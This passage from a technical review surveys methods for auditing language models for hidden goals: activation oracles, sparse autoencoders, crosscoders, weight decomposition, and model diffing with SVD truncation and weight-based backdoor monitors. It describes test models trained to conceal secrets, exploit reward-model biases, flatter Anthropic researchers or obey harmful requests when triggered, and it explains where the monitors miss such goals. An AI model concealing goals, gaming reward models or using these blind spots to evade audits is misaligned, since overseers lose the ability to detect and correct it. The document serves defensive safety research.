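A small language model served as the auditor and guessed the secret from one exchange and the output of one method. Two of the methods were black-box. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of the audited model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continued. In the other, the audited model wrote the user's next message, where its training to conceal the secret might not apply. Besides the lens, the white-box methods included listing the tokens whose vectors were most similar to the activation, and describing the active features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few features from a large dictionary. Each white-box method used activations from a single middle layer.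 The token positions depended on the secret. When the secret was the user's gender, for example, the activations came from words like "I" and "my" in the user's message.

These are the results when the prompts asked for the secret outright. The first two columns give the percentage of correct guesses, and the third gives a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| Information for the auditor | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
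|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1 | 50 | 13 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 66 | 21 |
| Most similar tokens | 3 | 58 | 52 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 87 | 26 |
| Opening words of the answer | 4 | 95 | 96 |
| Model writes the user's message | 7 | 98 | 97 |

Having the model write the user's message worked best in all three settings, though it rarely revealed the secret word. The best white-box method was different for each secret.

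When the prompts asked for hints about the secret word, the logit lens raised correct guesses from 42 to 84 percent, but only 4 percent of guesses made with the lens were correct when the prompts asked for the word itself. Cywiński and colleagues explain this gap by noting that a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so the word may not be in the activations at all. An auditor who applies the lens only to refusals could miss a goal that it would find in other responses.

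The team also mixed ten times as much ordinary chat into the training data for the secret-word and gender models. The white-box methods had worked unrealistically well without this chat in an earlier draft. Like the AuditBench team, the researchers suspect that secrets that arise less artificially would be more distributed.

### Asking another model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study, using LoRA and about a million examples. The examples include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

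The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the foreign activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle was trained on activations from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the model's depth, taken only from the original model, not from a fine-tuned one. Even so, when it read the middle layer of the secret-word models, it guessed 21 percent of the secret words, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. On the hidden instructions, it scored 59, compared with 52 for the best earlier white-box method and 97 for the best black-box method.

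Other researchers have varied how much of the model the oracle reads. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle, at three depths, whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use, and swaps the order of the two options because the oracle may be biased toward the last one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses Choi and colleagues' method of feeding the activations from every layer into the corresponding layers of the oracle. Such an oracle could in principle combine weak traces of a goal from many layers, but a correct answer wouldn't show which layers the traces came from.

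Oracles can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), they often answer even when their confidence is low, and in one test on safety tasks about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree reduces the number of invented answers. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not reliable evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

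### The cost of reading many places

If each reading has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent with five independent readings and 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent, with 40. Reading ten layers at four positions is enough to produce 40 readings. Neighboring layers share most of their content, so their errors tend to coincide and the true chance is usually lower, but the auditor doesn't know by how much.

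An auditor who tried the 1,000 random directions in Anthropic's experiment on labeled examples and reported only the best would have reported an AUC of 0.953, even though all the directions were random. The auditor should choose the direction, layer and position on one set of transcripts and report the result on another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem on a version of BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and tested whether the main axes of variation at each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5 percent level, but a correction for multiple comparisons removes them. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 readings each one has to be significant at the 0.125 percent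 level.

Correction doesn't help with the earlier sentiment result, in which probes on BERT were not significantly better than probes on random versions of it. Random layers pass on information about which words are in the text, so the signal was real, but it didn't come from anything the network had learned. The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomized copies of the network and calculate

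p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1 percent. In a test on parts of speech, such as noun or verb, ordinary BERT beat its randomized copies only in the middle layers. The other layers contain this information too, but much of it is already in the token vectors.

An auditor who uses both remedies together would need at least 799 randomized copies to reach 0.125 percent. The auditor needs fewer copies if they record only each network's highest score across all 40 readings and compare these maximums. That is a single test, so 19 copies are enough to reach 5 percent.

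Beating a random network is also a weak test for an audit, since any trained model will contain information about deception that a random one doesn't. Cywiński and colleagues instead applied the logit lens to the original model, which had ordinary training but no secret word. The resulting words misled the auditor, whose rate of correct guesses fell from 42 to 19 percent.

### Information that the model doesn't use

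Even a reading that passes all these tests may pick up information that plays no part in the model's behavior. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the model can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. A state can carry information that the model doesn't use, just as a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's factory that people don't use to navigate.

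A probe tests the first condition. If the probe is much simpler than the model, its success also gives some support to the second, because later layers could presumably extract whatever a simple probe can. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues a child can, but may also follow clues the child can't. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent. Testing the last two conditions requires the auditor to change the activations and observe what happens to the behavior.

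The distinction is especially important for deception. A model needs some concept of deception to summarize a spy novel or warn a user about a phishing email, and a deception probe may respond during either task. When the model in the role-play study plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, it contradicts its default answer, but it is only playing the part that its instructions describe. An auditor would also need evidence that the model misleads people to achieve something before calling any of this a deceptive goal.

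## Separating overlapping features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what the auditor thought to look for, and superposition can make its direction overlap with those of harmless concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can address both problems by rewriting each activation vector as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The auditor can read the list without having a particular goal in mind, but a hidden goal will appear there only if the dictionary has a feature for it.

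### Why many features fit into few dimensions

A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. For two random directions, the cosine averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√d, which is about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

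Large overlaps are very rare. The probability that the cosine of two random directions is more than ε away from 0 is at most

2e^(−dε²/2)

N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is below one whenever N is less than e^(dε²/4). Some set of N directions must then have no such pair. In 1,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.2, at least about 22,000 directions can fit. In the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, at least about 780 million can fit, even with the stricter limit of ε = 0.1.

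Researchers had already suspected that networks exploit this room, and *Toy Models of Superposition* gave the first clear demonstration, in small trained networks. The drawback is that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If each feature i has a direction fᵢ of length 1 and is active with strength aᵢ, then projecting the activation onto f₁ gives

reading = a₁ + a₂(f₁·f₂) + a₃(f₁·f₃) + …

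Everything after a₁ is interference. Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Each contributes about 0.032, with a positive or negative sign, so they partly cancel and the total is typically √100 × 0.032, or about 0.32 of one feature's strength. With only 10 others active, it is about 0.1. Inactive features add nothing, so interference depends on how many features are active at once and hardly at all on how many the model stores.

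The overlap is tolerable when few features are active at once. Suppose the model stores 22,000 features and a later layer treats a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 10 features active, interference would have to reach five times its typical size to cause a false reading, which almost never happens. With 100 active, interference would exceed 0.5 about 6 percent of the time, so more than 1,200 inactive features would look active.

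*Toy Models* trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of constants. When the features were usually active, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

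In a regular pentagon, a single active feature gives readings of 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and setting b to −0.31 removes the rest, at the cost of lowering the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. A network without ReLU can't filter in this way. Its loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without ReLU, the second sum always makes it a bad trade to store more features than there are dimensions.

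Rare features cause little interference, but a network also gains little from storing them. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features tended to be better represented, and the length of a feature's direction was usually close to 1 or 0. A rare feature was therefore more likely to be missing than to be stored weakly. If the same holds in large models, a goal that is rarely relevant would need to matter a lot in training to get its own direction.

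### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are 0, and the decoder uses z to rebuild the activation:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f, often ReLU, sets many entries of z to exactly 0. Researchers call the entries of z latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself uses. Each latent's direction is its column in W_dec, and its value in z is how strongly it is active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 entries. On average, between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time.

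The standard training objective is to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the strengths of all the latents, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than x has dimensions could rebuild x perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents, a method called TopK. This also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which is that it makes the strengths too small.

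Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active at strength 2, so that x = (2, 2). With one latent for each feature, the sparsity penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of only 2.83. If the two features often occur together, training therefore favors a combined latent over two separate ones, even if the model uses the features separately.

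After training an SAE, researchers usually collect the passages on which each latent is most active and have a language model write a short label for that latent. An auditor can then search the labels or look for latents that are unusually active in the model being audited.

### How a goal can be left out or broken up

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and whatever it misses does not appear in its list of latents. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. When researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. A linear function of the activation predicts much of the error, so the error isn't just random noise. A goal could be represented in this error, so an auditor who relies on an SAE should also run a probe on x − x̂.

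A sparse autoencoder can have a low average reconstruction error and still miss rare features. Suppose about 20 equally strong features are active on any input, and one particular feature is active on one input in 10,000. Leaving that feature out of the dictionary increases the average error by only one part in 200,000 of the activations' total squared length, so giving it a latent would barely improve the training objective.

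Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the true features in artificial activations. They built the activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input. The most common features occurred about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 300,000. Four types of SAE each explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all for frequent features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

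Interference in this setup is severe, at about 0.44 of a feature's strength by the formula above. But interference doesn't explain the whole failure, since TopK recovered 99.9 percent when all features were equally frequent. The result is worrying for audits because a hidden goal may be relevant to very few prompts.

The auditor can partly compensate by choosing what text the SAE is trained on. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally have no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats do. To get good latents for a hidden goal this way, though, the auditor needs text that activates the goal.

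Even a frequent feature may not get its own latent. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, such as separate latents for different breeds of cat. In feature absorption, a narrow latent replaces a broad one on some of the inputs where the broad one should activate. A latent for words that begin with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because the latent for elephants already includes that information. Similarly, a latent for exploiting reward models could fail to activate on recipes if another latent for misplaced chocolate had absorbed it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

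Splitting can also make storage look more redundant than it is. An SAE with 20 latents for chocolate may have split a single feature of the model into 20 pieces, and another SAE might split it into five. The number of latents is therefore weak evidence of how many copies an auditor would have to remove.

### How reliable the dictionaries are

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can give an auditor substantially different lists of features, even if only their random starting values differ, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026). A latent can also fail to activate when someone rewords a passage without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that in TopK SAEs this happens mainly to rare features, whose activations are often close to the top-k cutoff. An auditor can guard against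 both problems by using several SAEs and several phrasings of each prompt.

Standard benchmarks don't settle which SAE to use. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions partly fixed at random values, much like the randomized networks used to check probes. In the mildest version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On a measure of how well a label predicts when a latent is active, these SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

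The near-tie is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 as long as the whole, which is large in a space where random directions have cosines of around 0.02. When the team fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and the editing score of another fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6, so training evidently contributes something. But even the fully random directions did as well as trained ones in one test of how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

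The benchmarks also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the most widely used suite and found that scores on two of its tests could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin also compared four similar SAE designs and found that only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish them, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

If the auditor already has a candidate goal, an SAE may not be the best tool. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. Directions calculated straight from the activations scored 84.5, while directions from an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. The case for SAEs is stronger at the start of an audit, when nobody knows what to look for.

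### Feature 30277

After the replication of the reward-model test model had gone through its final round of training, the automated interrogator and two other black-box techniques that had worked at earlier stages all failed on it. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE's training data included neither the planted documents nor any activations from the test model.

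The team ran the test model on the prompts from its DPO training. For each feature in the dictionary, they added up the activations on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. Feature 30277 stood out. In the chats, it was active where the model:

- gave a country's population in parentheses
- wrote numbers with unnecessary decimal places
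- recommended movies
- encouraged the user to vote
- turned a question about differences into compare-and-contrast lists

It was also active on the planted documents, both where they mentioned the fictitious Oxford study and where they described each of the biases.

In the original model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms and discussions of technology. It also responded to text about machine learning, which may explain how training connected it with reward models. An auditor who relied on a label written for the original model could easily have dismissed it as a feature for technical content.

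The team had not run an auditing game with human investigators, and they don't know whether finding this feature would have helped an investigator. They already had the list of biases when they recognized the pattern. An auditor without the list would see decimals, movie tips and encouragement to vote, which is strange enough to investigate but doesn't point to reward models. An auditor who could search the training data would be much better off, because the passages that activate the feature describe the biases explicitly.

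### Whether one feature means one mechanism

Sheshadri and colleagues take the finding as a sign that the model learned a common mechanism behind its different behaviors. This is plausible because movie tips and decimal places have little in common on the surface, and one feature would have no obvious reason to respond to so many behaviors if training had instilled some 50 unrelated habits. The link to the documents is also consistent with the model connecting its behavior to what it has read about reward models.

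But the feature could be active in all these places without causing any of the behavior. Perhaps it responds to text that resembles the planted documents, while something else determines what the model writes. It could also mark a side effect of DPO, which rewarded all of these behaviors together and may have pushed the activations in one shared direction whenever any of them occurs, even if each has its own cause. Or the feature may partly respond to the wording itself, since populations and decimals are common in technical text. The team reports how the original model responds to ordinary chats but not to the same biased answers, which would help rule out this last explanation.

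The team also reports only activations, with no experiment that changes the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues class features being active together as weak evidence for a mechanism, and a targeted change with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. An auditor could make such a change with

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

where z′ is the list of latents with one value changed. This adds or subtracts that latent's direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Replacing x with a rebuilt activation would also delete the reconstruction error, and the behavior might change for that reason.

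If feature 30277 drives the behavior, turning it up on neutral prompts should produce biased answers, including some that exploit the five biases held back from DPO. Turning it down should make many of the biases less frequent at once. If turning it down has no effect, the feature may still be part of the mechanism, because redundant pathways can produce the behavior without it.

Success wouldn't be conclusive either. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024). A toy version has two numbers, A and B. A tracks a concept, but no later layer uses it. B affects the output, but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. A researcher tests the diagonal direction, halfway between the two, by copying the value along it from a run with the concept (A = 1, B = 0) into a run without it (A = 0, B = 0). The activation becomes (½, ½). B is no longer 0, so the output changes,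 and the model appears to use the diagonal direction. But the edit changed the output through B, which is never active on ordinary inputs.

### Dictionaries that cover several layers

An ordinary SAE reads one layer, so it can give an incomplete picture of a goal that takes shape over several. Running a separate SAE on each layer has the opposite problem, because information that persists in the residual stream gets a new latent in every dictionary. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads L layers at once and describes them all with the same latents:

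z = f(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂ₖ = Dₖz + bₖ for each layer k

One latent can then represent a feature at every layer where the feature appears. Barez and colleagues note that this removes the duplicates. One might infer that the feature is spread over the layers where the latent's direction in Dₖ is large.

That conclusion would often be wrong. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models. They set one layer's input at a time to 0 and recorded how much each latent's activation changed, then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest one. This score is 1 if a latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. For example, a latent that changes by 80 percent for one layer and 10 percent for each of the other seven scores 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. The average score was about 2,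 although the same calculation on the sizes of the directions gave more than 7.

Their remedy links the layers' weights mathematically and blanks out random layers during training, so that a latent can't rely on just one layer. This doubled the average to about 4 in the model they use as an illustration. In another model, latents for meaningful categories such as US states scored close to 7, while latents for digits or closing brackets scored about 1. The new dictionaries also outperformed ordinary crosscoders and single-layer SAEs on six classification tasks.

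An auditor still can't use this score to count the copies of a goal in a model. Blanking out layers trains the dictionary to read the same information from several places, but that information may all come from a single source, and the model may use it at only one layer.

### Decomposing the weights instead

SAEs and crosscoders describe activations, but any lasting goal has to be in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes early methods for breaking up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have since applied the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

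W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v and writes one output pattern u, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter. The method trains the parts so that only a few matter on any given input, and the rest can be switched off, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. To enforce this, it searches for the combinations of switched-off parts that change the output most.

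This requirement makes it hard to split one mechanism into many narrow parts, because the supposedly unused parts would interfere whenever they were left on. When the team varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With methods that decompose activations, the number in use grew almost as fast as the dictionary. The parts also don't have to match the model's architecture. Those responsible for attention to the previous word spanned several heads, even though one head in the second layer looked like the obvious place for it.

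The method could still miss redundant copies. If two parts can each produce a behavior alone, the method has to mark one of them as important, but switching off the other changes nothing while the first is on. Because the objective favors marking as few parts as possible, the method could list the second part as playing no role. Two parts that cancel each other are easier to detect, because switching off just one of them changes the output.

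The decomposition is also far from exact. With only the important parts left on, the small model performs about as well as it did after 12 percent of its original training. A longer search for damaging combinations still finds sets of "unimportant" parts that change the output drastically. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model over 100 times larger, by tying each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. Neither study looked for a planted goal. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, a narrower use that would suit an audit.

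## Comparing a model with the version before fine-tuning

A language model learns nearly all its general knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, and fine-tuning leaves most of it unchanged. This knowledge includes the concepts of lying and secrecy, which can set off a deception probe even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. The version from before fine-tuning has the same knowledge, so most of it cancels when an auditor subtracts one version from the other, which narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

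Comparing versions helps even an auditor who can only read outputs. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team gave a model subtle habits, such as reversing its usual indentation in Python code when the prompt mentions an animal. An AI auditor that could question both versions noticed the reversed indentation, but not that animals triggered it. An auditor with only the altered version reported instead that the model named almost all dogs and cats Barnaby, which the unaltered model presumably did too.

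A white-box auditor can compare the two versions in two ways. The first is to run both on the same text and subtract their activations at the same layer and position:

δ = h_after − h_before

The second is to subtract each weight matrix from its counterpart:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

Comparing the two models' activations on a text can miss a goal that the text doesn't activate. The weight differences contain everything that fine-tuning changed, but they consist of millions or billions of unlabeled numbers.

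### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on the first few tokens of unrelated text, are often enough to reveal what it was fine-tuned on. For example, if a model was fine-tuned on thousands of documents about baking cakes, the differences on the first few tokens of a news article could reveal that topic.

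Researchers ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The average is a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text. They interpreted this shift with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into another prompt and records the model's next-word predictions. They also added a multiple of the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a fondness for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. When they amplified its shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

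The team tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on harmful advice such as risky investment tips, six had been trained to keep a word secret, and one was the cat-loving model. GPT-5 acted as the auditor. With the readings and up to five prompts to both versions, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent when it had 50 prompts and no readings. It was less successful at identifying the details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30 percent of the models with the readings and for 1 percent without them.

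Minder and colleagues explain the shift as overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always favoring cake-related text. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the shift with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the training documents in all three models tested and improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them.

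If so, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten planted documents reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of each, the auditor's average score never rose above 2. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of the drop.

Chat training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace of this kind. The traces of narrow training were strong enough to remain readable alongside the effects of chat training. The auditor did about equally well when the team compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so that the difference included both kinds of training.

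### Splitting a weight change into components

To read a weight change, researchers usually start with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component has an input pattern v and an output pattern u, as in the weight decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues. Here both patterns have length 1, and the singular value σ is the component's strength. The strongest component comes first. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns.

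Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

(4 2; 2 4) = (3 3; 3 3) + (1 −1; −1 1)

The first component turns the input (1, 1) into (6, 6), so its strength is 6. The second turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its strength is 2. Each gives zero for the other's input.

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its nonzero components, which is two here, even though the first does most of the work. The stable rank takes their strengths into account:

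stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

In the example, the stable rank is (36 + 4)/36, or about 1.1. Two equally strong components would give 2. The reciprocal of the stable rank is the first component's share of the matrix's total squared size, here 36/40, or 90 percent. A stable rank below 2 therefore means that the first component accounts for more than half of that total.

### Keeping only the strongest component

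SVD rank truncation, one of two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, keeps only the first component of every weight change. In the example above, (4 2; 2 4) becomes (3 3; 3 3). The auditor adds the truncated changes to the original model and questions the resulting model.

The idea came from the adapters in AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models trained to hide a behavior. In one adapter that the researchers examined closely, most of the weight changes had stable ranks between 1 and 2, although a rank-64 adapter has room for many more components. The researchers guessed that the strongest component held the planted behavior and weaker ones held the effects of training the model to conceal it.

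Researchers truncated every matrix in each model and asked the model 15 general questions that invited a confession, such as which quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviors, and an attempt counted as a success if at least one was right. One model, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, admitted to nothing worse than hedging too much when it had its full adapter. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

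The success rate was 85 to 98 percent for models trained on documents about their behavior, but only 18 to 38 percent for models trained on example transcripts. The latter is no better than ordinary prompting, which succeeds about 40 percent of the time.

One likely reason is that truncation can at best undo the concealment training. Before that training, the document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5 percent. If a model never learned to describe its behavior, removing the concealment will not make it confess much. The transcript-trained models also had somewhat higher stable ranks, so one component captured less of each change. Half of their training conversations were ordinary, which may have made the changes less concentrated, much as mixing in web text weakened the traces in activations.

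The success rates for document-trained models therefore show that a description of the behavior survives truncation. An auditor could test separately whether the behavior itself survives by giving the truncated model prompts where the behavior should appear.

### Whether the first component is the behavior

Nobody has verified that the first component holds the behavior and the later ones the concealment. SVD always produces perpendicular components, but the changes learned in training need not be perpendicular. Suppose one matrix has learned to output (3, 0) when the planted behavior is relevant and (1.2, 1.6) when someone asks about it, and the inputs in the two cases are perpendicular. The first component's output direction is then about (0.97, 0.23), which matches the direction of neither learned output.

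After truncation, the matrix outputs about (1.5, 0.3) when someone asks. Only the concealment depends on the second number, which has dropped from 1.6 to 0.3. So truncation could weaken concealment and produce a confession even if both components contain a mix of the two lessons.

AuditBench trained the behavior and the concealment as separate adapters and then added them together, so researchers could directly measure how much of each adapter the first component contains. They could also remove only the first component and check whether the model still conceals the behavior.

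The other method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adversarial decoding, compares only the two models' next-token scores and amplifies the differences. This brings out words that the fine-tuned model would otherwise be very unlikely to say. The method performs as well as truncation but does not require inspecting the weights. The concealed information is evidently easy to recover in these models, so success with truncation is weak evidence about exactly where that information is stored.

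Even if the guess is right, the behavior is concentrated only within each matrix. A model with 40 layers and seven adapted matrices in each would keep 280 separate changes after truncation. The experiment applied all of them together, so it can't show whether changes to a few layers would be enough to produce the behavior. An auditor could test this, and look for redundant copies, by applying the truncated changes to one group of layers at a time.

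### Using weight changes to monitor activations

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the strongest components of the weight changes to detect a hidden behavior while a model is running. In each layer, the method takes the changes to the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention heads and one in the MLP. It uses the output patterns of the strongest components as directions to monitor. With 20 components per matrix, a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions.

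For each direction, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary conversations. It flags a new conversation that falls outside the range and then widens the range to include it. After many similar conversations, the *n*th has a chance of about 1/*n* of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

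2t/n

For 1,280 directions, this is 2.6 percent after 100,000 conversations. It keeps falling as the monitor sees more.

The researchers tested 13 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The trigger made these models comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged between 44 and 100 percent of the responses to triggered prompts and raised false alarms on at most 1.2 percent of ordinary prompts. When it also deleted the flagged directions from the activations, the attacks failed entirely in nine of the models, which is evidence that the directions help cause the behavior.

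The monitor can't flag anything until the trigger is used. An auditor inspecting a model before release may never come across the trigger, so Zhong and Raghunathan also tried another approach on three widely used chat models. They ran about a million conversations through each model and looked at those that scored highest or lowest along the monitored directions. For OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, 1.6 percent of these extreme conversations mentioned the image generator Midjourney, compared with 0.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which was run on the same full set. The team traced the topic to a dataset of shared chats in OLMo's training mix.

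Weight changes from ordinary chat training can therefore be informative too, even though Minder and colleagues found almost no trace of that training in activations on unrelated text. But requests for image prompts are common and openly visible. A hidden goal that affects few conversations could be much harder to recognize among the extremes.

In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a summary of the same work, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method can't handle superposition. A matrix that writes to 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 components, all perpendicular, so one component can combine parts of several overlapping features.

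### Training a model to describe its own weight change

A third approach is to train a model to report what fine-tuning did to it, without the decomposition. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 rank-1 LoRA adapters, each making a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt begins with the right code. For example, one model compares everything to basketball, but only after a code starting with 432.

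The team then trained a single additional adapter on 4,660 of these models. With this interpreter added, each model had to name its own topic when asked what it had been trained on. Both adapters are simply added to the original weights:

W = W₀ + ΔW + A

where ΔW is the change to explain and A is the interpreter. The training keeps A the same while ΔW varies, so A has to work for changes it has never seen.

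On the 100 models held back from training, answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking the fine-tuned models directly scored 1.21, and having another language model guess from their answers to 20 questions scored 1.38. The interpreter never needed the code, and it did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training.

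The same approach couldn't find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained interpreters to report the three digits of the code, and none of the 100 answers was correct for any of the five models they tried. Finding a trigger may be a harder problem. Someone reading a program can see that it will print "yes" for the right password without being able to work out the password.

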